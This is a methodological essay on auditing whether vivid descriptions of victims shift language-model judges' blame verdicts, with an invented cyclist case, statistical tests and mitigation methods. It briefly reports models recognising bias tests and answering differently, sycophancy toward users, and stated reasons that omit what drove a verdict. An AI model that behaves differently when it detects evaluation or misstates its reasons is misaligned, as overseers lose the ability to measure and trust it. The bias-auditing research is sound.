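A vivid account usually contains more facts than a plain one. The easiest way to keep them equal is to write the vivid version first, list every fact in it, and then state those facts flatly in the bare version. For the cyclist case, the bare version could be:

> Tom Reeve, a married father of one, turned his car right across a cycle lane after one glance in the mirror and hit Helen Doyle, a married mother of two who was cycling home with shopping. She was conscious and cried out in pain. Her left leg broke in two places and took five months to heal.

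And the vivid version:

> Tom Reeve, a married father of one, glanced once in the mirror and turned his car right across a cycle lane. He hit Helen Doyle, who was cycling home to her husband and two children with the shopping for their Sunday lunch. She lay awake among split bags and rolling oranges and cried out in pain. Her left leg broke in two places and healed after five months.

The bare text has 56 words and the vivid one has 69. The other three versions also have 69.

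| Version | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Add to the bare text: "Her bicycle has a nine-digit frame number, which she registered online in March." |
| Graver injury | Take the neutral text and change the injury: "Her left leg broke in two places and surgeons later removed it." |
| Vivid driver | In the bare text, replace "a married father of one" with "who was driving home to his wife with their baby daughter's first pair of shoes in the boot" |

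The dull sentence in the neutral version describes Doyle's bicycle rather than the road, so that she gets about as much space as in the vivid version. The graver version keeps the same fracture and changes only its consequences, because a worse fracture could suggest that Reeve was driving faster.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Neutral against bare | A longer text with more words about the victim |
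| Vivid against neutral | Vividness, with the facts and the length held constant |
| Graver injury against neutral | A worse outcome from the same driving |
| Vivid driver against neutral | Vivid detail about the accused |

The main comparison is between the vivid and neutral descriptions of the victim, and the other versions help explain the result. If describing the driver vividly also raises blame, the model may be reacting to vivid writing in general. If it lowers blame, sympathy for whichever person is described vividly is a better explanation. The effect of vividness can also be compared with the effect of a graver injury, since Reeve's driving is the same whether or not the leg heals.

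This design measures only the effect of how the facts are told. To measure the effect of the family details as well, a researcher can add a version that leaves them out.

The effect of one kind of vivid detail may not hold for others, so the cases should include a mix of details about victims' families, descriptions of scenes and victims' own words. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of 14.8 million prompts, where different cues to the same social group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

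### Checking the versions

An audit of 400 cases needs 2,000 texts, so a researcher will probably have a model draft them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that models change more than they are instructed to. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was rewriting. Their solution is to have the model rewrite the original as a vivid text, then rewrite that text as a neutral one. The researcher compares the two rewrites. Typos have been corrected in both, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

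The method assumes that the model makes the same unwanted changes when it adds vivid detail as when it removes it. That is doubtful, because the model has to invent something only when it adds detail. People therefore need to check the texts.

One group reads the two versions side by side and lists every fact that appears in only one of them. For instance, if the vivid version mentioned "the shopping for that evening's supper", a careful reader might infer that it could have been getting dark, which would make Doyle harder to see. Changing the meal to "Sunday lunch" avoids this problem.

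A different group reads a single version and answers factual questions about the conduct, the harm and the evidence, such as how many times Reeve looked, how long the injury lasted and whether anyone disputes what happened. These readers shouldn't rate how careless Reeve was, because vividness may change people's opinions about that too, and discarding every pair in which it did would remove the effect the study is trying to measure.

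Researchers can rewrite a dispute without changing what it is about. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two reviewers checked 100 rewritten Reddit disputes. Both thought every rewrite preserved the central conflict, and 94% of the rewrites passed all the checks.

A model is a poor substitute for these readers. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, asked two trained annotators to mark passages in 50 news articles that might bias a reader, including passages likely to trigger the identifiable victim effect. The annotators agreed only moderately about which articles contained such a passage (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Models did much worse at locating biasing passages of all kinds, and tended to mark text that only resembled them.

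### Questions, cases and models

The model should answer each question in a fresh conversation, because one answer can influence the next one. The main question is whether Reeve was at fault, yes or no, under a stated standard of careful driving. A rating of his blame from 0 to 100 can detect smaller changes. Separate questions cover how much blame Doyle deserves and what the remedy should be, such as damages or a driving ban. Ratings of how serious the injury was and how easily Reeve could have avoided the collision help show why a verdict changed.

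The wording of the instructions can affect a model's verdict more than the case itself does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models on Reddit disputes and changed only the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, and moving the same instructions into the system message (the part of a prompt where a developer sets a model's task) changed 22.5%. When the instructions didn't ask for a judgment, the models often gave advice instead, and the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

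A platform that audits its own moderation model should use its own prompt, while a researcher making a more general claim should spread the model's answers over many prompts. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) compared ways of dividing 200 answers per model among the prompts in a test of stereotypes. The bias score differed from the score on the full set of 360 prompts by an average of 10.6 points when all the answers came from one prompt, and by 1.9 points when they were spread at random over all the prompts.

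The test should include both clear and borderline cases. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, rewriting a post changed the verdict 8.9% of the time if the model had originally blamed only the other person, but 50.6% of the time if it had blamed everyone. Results for the two groups should be reported separately, because using only clear cases could hide a large effect and using only borderline ones would exaggerate the effect in ordinary work.

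To find the close cases, a researcher can run the neutral version several times and see where the model's answers vary. The researcher shouldn't reuse those runs in the results, because some cases will look close only because a few answers happened to be atypical. Those cases would then seem to change when later answers were more typical.

A study should have several models judge every case and should report each model's results separately. None of these models should have written the texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not use the model that rewrote their texts as a judge, in case it favoured its own style.

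### The noise floor

A flip rate is hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the rate at which a model changes its verdict on identical text. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times, GPT-4.1 gave at least one different verdict on 3.9% of posts and DeepSeek V3 did so on 13.4%.

They conclude that trivial edits, which changed 7.5% of verdicts, mostly fall within this noise. This comparison makes the models look less sensitive to edits than they are. It overestimates the noise because three runs of the same text have more chances to disagree than the two verdicts in a pair. Gan and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with three answers on each side. Answers disagreed 10.5% of the time across three wordings of a question, against 6.3% across three identical calls.

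Both versions in a pair also need the same number of runs. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of blaming Reeve whichever version it reads. It will blame him in a majority of three neutral runs about 10% of the time, but in a single vivid run 20% of the time. Comparing the two would show a net shift of about 10 points even though the vivid description had no effect.

Comparing the effect of vivid description with the variation between repeated runs is not enough, because models also react to rewording that doesn't change the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 919 medical exam cases. It changed its answer in 14.9% of them when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. In a separate test on medical triage, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the noise between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger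 than the effect of a paraphrase.

The amount of rewording also affects the answer. On one triage question, the answer flipped 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the words, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%. An audit of vividness therefore needs a second neutral version that differs from the first by as many words as the vivid version does. If the vivid version shifts blame no more than the second neutral version does, vividness probably didn't cause the shift.

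Yang and colleagues compared the effects of four kinds of edit with those of paraphrases. Only a "colorful" style, with exclamations and words such as "really" and "very", had a significantly larger effect, and only in the smaller of two Llama models. The outcome was medical advice rather than blame, but the result suggests that expressive language can have an effect beyond that of ordinary rewording.

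Changing the narrator can have a much larger effect on verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a Reddit post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. If the neutral text is a police summary and the vivid one is in Doyle's own voice, the change of narrator could hide any effect of vividness.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One model judges 400 cases, once in the neutral version and once in the vivid one.

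| | Vivid: at fault | Vivid: not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: at fault | 190 | 10 |
| Neutral: not at fault | 30 | 170 |

The model assigns blame in 200 of the 400 neutral versions (50%) and 220 of the 400 vivid ones (55%). It assigns blame only in the vivid version in 30 pairs and only in the neutral version in 10, so the net shift is 20 pairs out of 400, or 5 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce that imbalance. It uses only the 40 pairs that flipped, because the other 360 favour neither direction. If vividness made no difference, each flip would be like a coin toss. The statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flip, divided by their total:

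> (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time, so vividness almost certainly had some effect in these cases.

This version of the test is an approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version when there are few flips, because the traditional exact test is too cautious. In their example from a medical study, seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gave 0.039.

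The size of the effect matters as much as its existence. The standard error of the net shift, which measures its uncertainty, is:

> √(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² / 400) / 400 = √39 / 400 ≈ 1.56 points

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points.

The flip rate in this example is 10%, twice the net shift, because it counts all 40 changes regardless of direction. The flip rate was also roughly twice the net shift for GPT-5 mini in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*.

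A model can have a high flip rate without leaning strongly in one direction. Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences changed more often tended to show less systematic bias, so ranking models by flip rate could make the least biased one look worst.

The other versions help to interpret the 5 points. Suppose the neutral version adds 1 point of fault compared with the bare one, and the amputated leg adds 2 points compared with the neutral version. Length can't explain the shift, because the neutral and vivid texts are equally long. The oranges also probably didn't raise fault by implying that Doyle was badly hurt, since the amputated leg raised it by less than they did.

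### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If McNemar's test shows no significant difference, any effect may be too small to matter, or the audit may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test can distinguish these possibilities. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual method in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. If the whole 90% interval lies within that margin of zero, the data rule out an effect that large in either direction.

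With a margin of 3 points either way, four invented audits would lead to four different conclusions:

| Pairs | Towards blame | Away from blame | Net shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.4 to 7.6 | There is a shift, and it may well matter |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0.0 | −2.6 to 2.6 | Any net shift is too small to matter |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | −3.3 to 5.3 | Inconclusive |
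| 2,000 | 80 | 50 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 | There is a shift, but it is too small to matter |

Even in the original example, the lower end of the interval is below 3 points, so the audit doesn't quite establish that the effect is large enough to matter. In the example where 20 pairs flipped in each direction, 40 people got a different verdict because of the wording or noise. An equivalence test on the net shift does not detect these changes because they cancel out.

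Researchers have to choose the margin by judgment, since no formula gives it. For a platform that handles 100,000 abuse reports a year, a net shift of 3 percentage points means 3,000 more findings against the accused, which many people would already consider too many. Comparing the margin with known effects can help. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence saying that other people thought the narrator was wrong, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points for a different measure, on the grounds that the gaps between groups of models were much larger, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7.

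The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because anyone can find a margin that fits the data afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes its margins from the data, and rightly uses them only to state which effects it can exclude.

An audit needs many cases to show that any shift falls within a narrow margin. If 10% of pairs flip and the true net shift is zero, it needs about 950 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the shift is within 3 percentage points.

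In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. They found no racial or gender difference that remained significant after correction. Their first set of job rankings was too small to rule out the penalty that an earlier study had reported, so they collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applicants, which did rule it out. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. For loans and medical care, the rankings remained too imprecise to settle the question.

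They also tested their method by planting artificial gaps of known size in the medical rankings. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. An audit of blame can include a similar check. In some extra texts, Reeve could be reading his phone as he turns, which should sharply raise the fault ratings. In others, Doyle could register the bicycle in April instead of March, which shouldn't change them.

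### What could go wrong

A ceiling effect can make a biased model look fair. If the model blames Reeve in 98% of neutral versions, the vivid version can add at most 2 percentage points. The blame rating can help reveal the bias, as can the probabilities that some models report for each possible answer. Yang and colleagues found that changing a man's biography to a woman's made a model lean away from "professor" and towards "nurse", and that the reverse change had the opposite effect. Yet gender swaps in both directions together produced only 0.7 points more flips than paraphrases did.

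A model's training data may include published cases and people's verdicts on them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 to reduce that risk. New cases that the researcher keeps private are safer, but a famous trial with the names changed does not count as new.

A model may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed their models the same application under four names and later asked what the request had been for. The models had ranked the four applications equally every time, and 89% of the time they described the request, in their own words, as a test of bias. They almost never did so when shown only one application. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that making a gender test more obvious increased models' use of gender-neutral pronouns, so recognition can also change the answers. Putting the neutral and vivid versions of the cyclist case in one prompt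 would probably reveal the test, so each conversation should contain only one version.

When researchers ask a model whether it recognized the test, an open question is less likely to suggest the answer than a list of possible purposes. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list that included a fairness test, the models chose that option for 74% of the disguised rankings that contained no racial contrast.

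The researcher should report refusals for each version and recalculate the result with all of them counted as findings of fault, then with none. If a model declines to judge 20 of the 400 vivid versions, the missing answers could move the net shift by up to 5 points in either direction, which could erase the whole effect in the worked example. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) was similarly cautious with 35 answers that its software couldn't read, counting them in a way that could not inflate the bias it was measuring.

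Missing answers can also leave one version of an accident without its pair. The average of all vivid versions is misleading if the neutral average comes from a different set of accidents. A similar problem arose in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, where a change of wording seemed to put Black applicants at a disadvantage. The schedule had unintentionally given Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. The disadvantage disappeared when they compared the same applications.

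Repeated runs do not create new cases. If the researcher ran every pair in the worked example ten times and counted 4,000 pairs, the same pattern would give a McNemar statistic of 100 and an interval of 4.2 to 5.8 points. This would overstate the precision, because the audit would still cover only 400 accidents. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports effect sizes d above 30 that come from three nearly identical runs, and warns against interpreting them in the usual way. The solution is to combine the runs of each case and treat the case as the unit of analysis. Similarly, five models that judge the same 400 accidents don't provide 2,000 independent cases.

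Finally, four comparisons, three questions and five models give 60 tests, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if descriptions had no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran named one main test before they collected any data, and corrected their 36 planned comparisons with a procedure that limits the expected share of false findings. Here the main test should compare vivid with neutral descriptions on the question of fault in the borderline cases. If only one model shifts, on only one of the other questions, the researcher should repeat the test on new cases before believing the result.

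## Ways to reduce the effect, and how well they work

If an audit finds that a model blames Tom Reeve more after reading about the oranges in the road, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore that detail. Courts have long relied on similar instructions, and researchers have tested them on mock jurors since the 1950s.

### Telling the judge to ignore it

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted jurors' verdicts toward the side it supported, and a judge's instruction to disregard it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

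The legal scholar Sklansky (2013) thinks critics have made too much of results like these. In the 33 published experiments Sklansky lists, instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. In a 1959 study of a car collision case, jurors awarded more money after an instruction to disregard the defendant's insurance. In a 1973 study, an instruction completely removed the effect of a previous conviction, although later authors often described that result as a failure. Some experiments compared instructed jurors with people who had never heard the evidence, which tests whether an instruction removes the evidence's effect completely, not whether it reduces it. Most experiments also left out deliberation, which seems to improve compliance because jurors remind each other what to set aside, a benefit that a language model judging alone doesn't have.

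Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to improve on the standard instruction. Their 624 participants read about a killing in a bar fight, and most also read about the defendant's old conviction. One group got four extra measures: they promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, gave advice for future jurors, read the judge's reason for excluding the conviction, and read a defence lawyer's attack on the prosecution's motives for mentioning it. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the standard instruction alone as with the extra measures.

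That result only just passed a one-tailed test, and the four groups in the experiment did not differ significantly overall. The old conviction had also barely raised guilty verdicts. Jurors who got the package convicted less often than people who had never heard about the conviction, so the package may simply have made them more lenient.

The best test of such instructions on models is in Christian and Mazor (2026), *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also ran each decision with race and gender removed, which showed what the model would have answered without that information.

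The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from these blinded ones, measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so a difference of one logit means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about race or gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
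| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Some narrowed the gaps between demographic groups, but they often also changed the models' overall rate of yes answers. Similarly, an instruction to ignore Helen Doyle's family might make the model treat the vivid and bare versions alike, but also make it harsher or more lenient towards drivers in general. To detect that change, an audit has to compare the verdicts given under the instruction with the model's original verdicts on the neutral text.

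Giving a model a redacted complaint doesn't help much if the original is still in the conversation, as the last row of the table shows.

Instructions and warnings have had mixed results on other tasks. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that an instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently reduce its effect on moral judgments, and increased it in two small models. A warning worked better in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), where showing judges scores supposedly from an earlier evaluation shifted the ratings of seven of the eight models. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on 441 samples, a warning reduced the scores' estimated effect on accuracy to zero, give or take about 5 percentage points. A warning may work better there because an earlier score is one labelled item, while vivid detail runs through the whole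 account.

Warnings can also overcorrect. Christian and Mazor gave the models 60 disputes between two people, with both sides' accounts in full, and changed only which account the user called "my side". GPT-4.1 favoured the user by an average of 9.3 logits. When instructed not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other person by 5.9 logits. Similarly, a moderation model warned about emotional complaints might start to discount true ones.

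### Blind charging by prosecutors

Removing a detail before the judge reads the case means the judge doesn't have to ignore it. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of this approach in a large US district attorney's office, where prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect based mainly on a police report. The researchers' software replaced mentions of race, names, hair and eye colour, and places with labels such as "[Victim 1]", so that a reader could still follow who did what. A prosecutor recorded a provisional decision from the redacted report. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the whole file, made the final decision and explained any change in writing.

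The redaction worked well. In 30 reports that a researcher also redacted by hand, the software redacted 97% of what it should have, and 93% of its redactions were correct. A reader who tried to tell which redacted cases involved a Black suspect did only slightly better than a program given only the alleged crimes.

It is less clear whether blinding made the decisions fairer. After adjusting for differences between cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that blinded review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4). But they had found little sign of racial bias in that office's earlier decisions, so there may have been no bias to correct.

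Prosecutors reversed 144 of 416 provisional decisions (35%) after the second reading. They favoured charges in 68% of cases provisionally but brought them in only 57%. The provisional rate may have been higher because they expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence, or because they chose to charge when unsure. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also suggest that removing personal information made prosecutors more punitive, which is a reason to check how a neutral rewrite affects the accused as well as the victim.

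California has required a similar process since January 2025. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), Santa Clara County expected to spend about $4.3 million on it in 2025–26. The much smaller Sutter County bought a ready-made service and expected to spend $21,120. Prosecutors may exempt homicides, domestic violence and sex crimes, where victims' accounts are likely to be among the most harrowing. Yolo County started using the process in 2021, but its effects there are not yet clear, according to GovTech. Stanford's *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* describes a planned randomised trial in up to a dozen offices.

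### Neutral rewriting and self-blinding

Software can find most mentions of race by searching for particular words. Vividness is harder to remove because it depends on how a whole passage is written, so a separate model would have to rewrite the complaint before the judge reads it.

The rewrite can easily delete facts about the victim's harm. In the vivid version of the cyclist case, Doyle "lay awake among split bags and rolling oranges and cried out in pain". A model that cuts this sentence as emotional also cuts the facts that she was conscious and in pain, which matter for damages. The bare version keeps both facts. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues faced a similar choice and left the victim's gender in the reports, because it can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was one-sided. A rewriting model needs a list of the kinds of facts to keep, and someone has to compare a sample of its rewrites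 with the originals.

Christian and Mazor tested a more elaborate method they call self-blinding. The model removes the biasing information from a prompt, uses a tool to send the rest to a fresh copy of itself, and reads the copy's answer before giving its own. When the researchers supplied a correct redaction and the copy's answer, both models usually followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no intervention, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

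The models were less reliable when they had to do this themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, they consulted a copy of themselves in only 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race in its messages to the copy, but under one of the instructions it left gendered pronouns in a third of those messages.

The models also sometimes rejected the blinded copy's judgment. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed that judgment 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. A platform would therefore do better to make the blinded call automatically and adopt its finding on fault than to let the first model reconsider. This requires an extra call and adds some delay. The evidence comes from two older models and covers details that take only a few words to hide, so vivid accounts would be a harder test of the method.

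### Deciding fault before harm

Another approach is to divide the decision into steps. The judge lists the facts, applies the rule to them, decides fault, and only then considers the harm and the remedy. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a similar system for Polish appeals. It extracts the facts and the legal provisions first, and its draft decision has to explain how the facts meet or fail each condition of the law. These steps were meant to stop the model from citing irrelevant or invented provisions, so the paper doesn't show whether they protect against vivid writing.

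Listing the facts doesn't ensure that a model uses them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), model judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Some claims had conflicting evidence, and the judges had the option to report the conflict. When they picked a side anyway, their own lists usually contained evidence against it, typically two items. Lists from two open-weight models contained such evidence less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A list still lets a reviewer see what evidence the verdict left out.

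It is safer to control what the judge sees at each step. Courts can do this with a split trial, in which the jury first decides whether the defendant is liable and hears the full evidence of the injuries only if so. In the guardrail lawsuit, a split trial would have kept the picture of the severed leg, and the disgust it aroused, out of the decision on liability. Salerno and Phalen did not test a split trial, so their experiment supports the reason for having one but does not show how well it works.

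Comparing how often claimants win in split and ordinary trials wouldn't settle that either, because a lower win rate in split trials could mean that jurors felt less sympathy or that they didn't hear medical evidence relevant to fault.

Splitting the decision into stages is easier with a model than with a jury. Jurors at the first stage may guess that somebody was badly hurt, and they can't forget what they have already heard. A model in a fresh conversation has only the information about the case that the prompt contains. However, changing the structure of the task can change the verdict for reasons unrelated to fairness, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva call "moral scaffolding". A platform that splits the decision should therefore repeat its audit.

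### Second looks, averages and panels

A model can also review its own verdict. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares several ways to reduce seven biases, such as favouring confident answers or the majority's opinion. The most broadly effective was to have the judge give a verdict, criticise it for a named bias, and then decide again. This worked better than naming the bias in the original prompt or using an outside model trained to detect bias. These biases affect how models grade answers, so the results may not apply to vivid descriptions of victims.

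This measure is stronger than an accountability prompt, which only tells the judge it will have to justify its decision. Models can usually give plausible reasons for either verdict, as Llama did when it judged the man who wouldn't move for his partner's degree.

Averaging a model's ratings of the vivid and neutral versions removes only half of the shift. If the model rates Reeve's blame at 64 for the vivid version and 60 for the neutral one, the average is 62. A platform that has a good neutral version could use the 60 instead. Comparing the two versions is more useful for choosing which cases to send to a human, namely those in which the verdicts differ. In the worked example of 400 accidents, that would mean a second model call for every case and human review for a tenth of them.

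A panel of different models protects against the quirks of any single model, but not against a bias they share. The four models in the Reddit audit all had a gender bias in the same direction, so a majority vote among them would probably have had the same bias.

### Training on matched pairs

A developer could instead train the model to give the same verdict on both versions. The training would reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for any difference within a pair:

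> penalty = λ × (blame in the vivid version − blame in the neutral version)²

Here λ sets how much the difference counts. The penalty alone isn't enough, because a model that blamed nobody would never be penalized. The training set also needs pairs in which the answer should change, such as the amputated leg when the question is about damages, or the model could learn to ignore injuries altogether.

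This method adds no work per case once training is finished, but it needs many carefully checked pairs and access to the model. Its effect might also not carry over to kinds of vivid detail that the pairs don't include, so a developer should keep some kinds out of the training set and use them only in the audit. Christian and Mazor cite earlier work in which sycophancy persisted despite this sort of further training.

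### Human review and appeal

Human reviewers can catch facts that a rewrite lost, but the original story may influence them too, as it influenced the mock jurors in the robbery experiment. A reviewer should read the neutral version first, record a judgment, and then read the original, as the prosecutors did. Anyone who changes the finding of fault should have to give a written reason that names a fact.

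An appeal should not rely only on the model's stated reasons, because they may leave out what influenced the verdict. The judges' reasons seem to have done this in the war-crimes experiment. The accused should be able to ask for a new verdict based on the neutral version of the text, and the victim should be able to point out anything important that the neutral version omits.

### The objection that rewriting silences victims

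If a platform reduces a victim's own account of an assault to a flat summary, she may feel that she wasn't heard. Even Bandes accepts that victims need to tell their stories. A summary can also hide harm that shows only in the details. "The user reports distress" could describe anything from a bad afternoon to months of fear.

The platform can keep the victim's full account on file, withhold it only while deciding fault, and then show it to whoever sets the sanction or award. Neutral rewriting can also help victims who write badly, are too shaken to write much, or are using a second language, because their complaints are no longer judged alongside more eloquent ones.

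Rewriting an account to remove details about the victim doesn't work when the effect on the victim is part of the violation. If a rule against harassment covers messages that would make a reasonable person afraid, the judge needs to know what the messages contained, how often they came and what the sender knew about the recipient. Removing that context to protect the accused would decide the case in the accused's favour. Small details may also be evidence in a dispute over whether the event happened, since another witness or a photograph can confirm them. The rewrite should then keep these details and state them plainly.

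The objection is a good argument against giving a judge the same plain summary for every purpose, but a much weaker one against leaving out the oranges when the judge has to decide whether one glance in the mirror was enough.

### The cyclist case, step by step

The best-supported sequence combines a neutral rewrite, a blinded decision on fault and a separate decision on the remedy. First, a model that won't judge the case lists the facts in the complaint and marks those that bear on Reeve's driving. It then writes a short text for the decision on fault:

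> A driver turned right across a cycle lane after one glance in the mirror and hit a cyclist.

The text leaves out the names, the cyclist's gender, both families and the broken leg. The injury would belong only if someone argued that it showed how fast Reeve was driving.

Next, the judge reads this text in a fresh conversation and decides whether the driving was careless under the legal standard. The platform or court records the answer before anyone opens the full account.

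If the answer is yes, the judge is given that finding and Doyle's own account in a second conversation. It considers the injury and the losses that followed from it, and looks for evidence of each. In a criminal case, it also considers whether the injury was severe enough for the more serious charge. The oranges should still make no difference to the award, which can be checked with a matched pair.

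If a human reviewer then notices that Doyle was wearing a reflective jacket, which is relevant to fault, the reviewer adds "The cyclist wore a reflective jacket" to the short text and asks for a new decision on fault in another fresh conversation. If the reviewer can point only to details that are irrelevant to fault, such as the boys or the Sunday lunch, the first decision stands.
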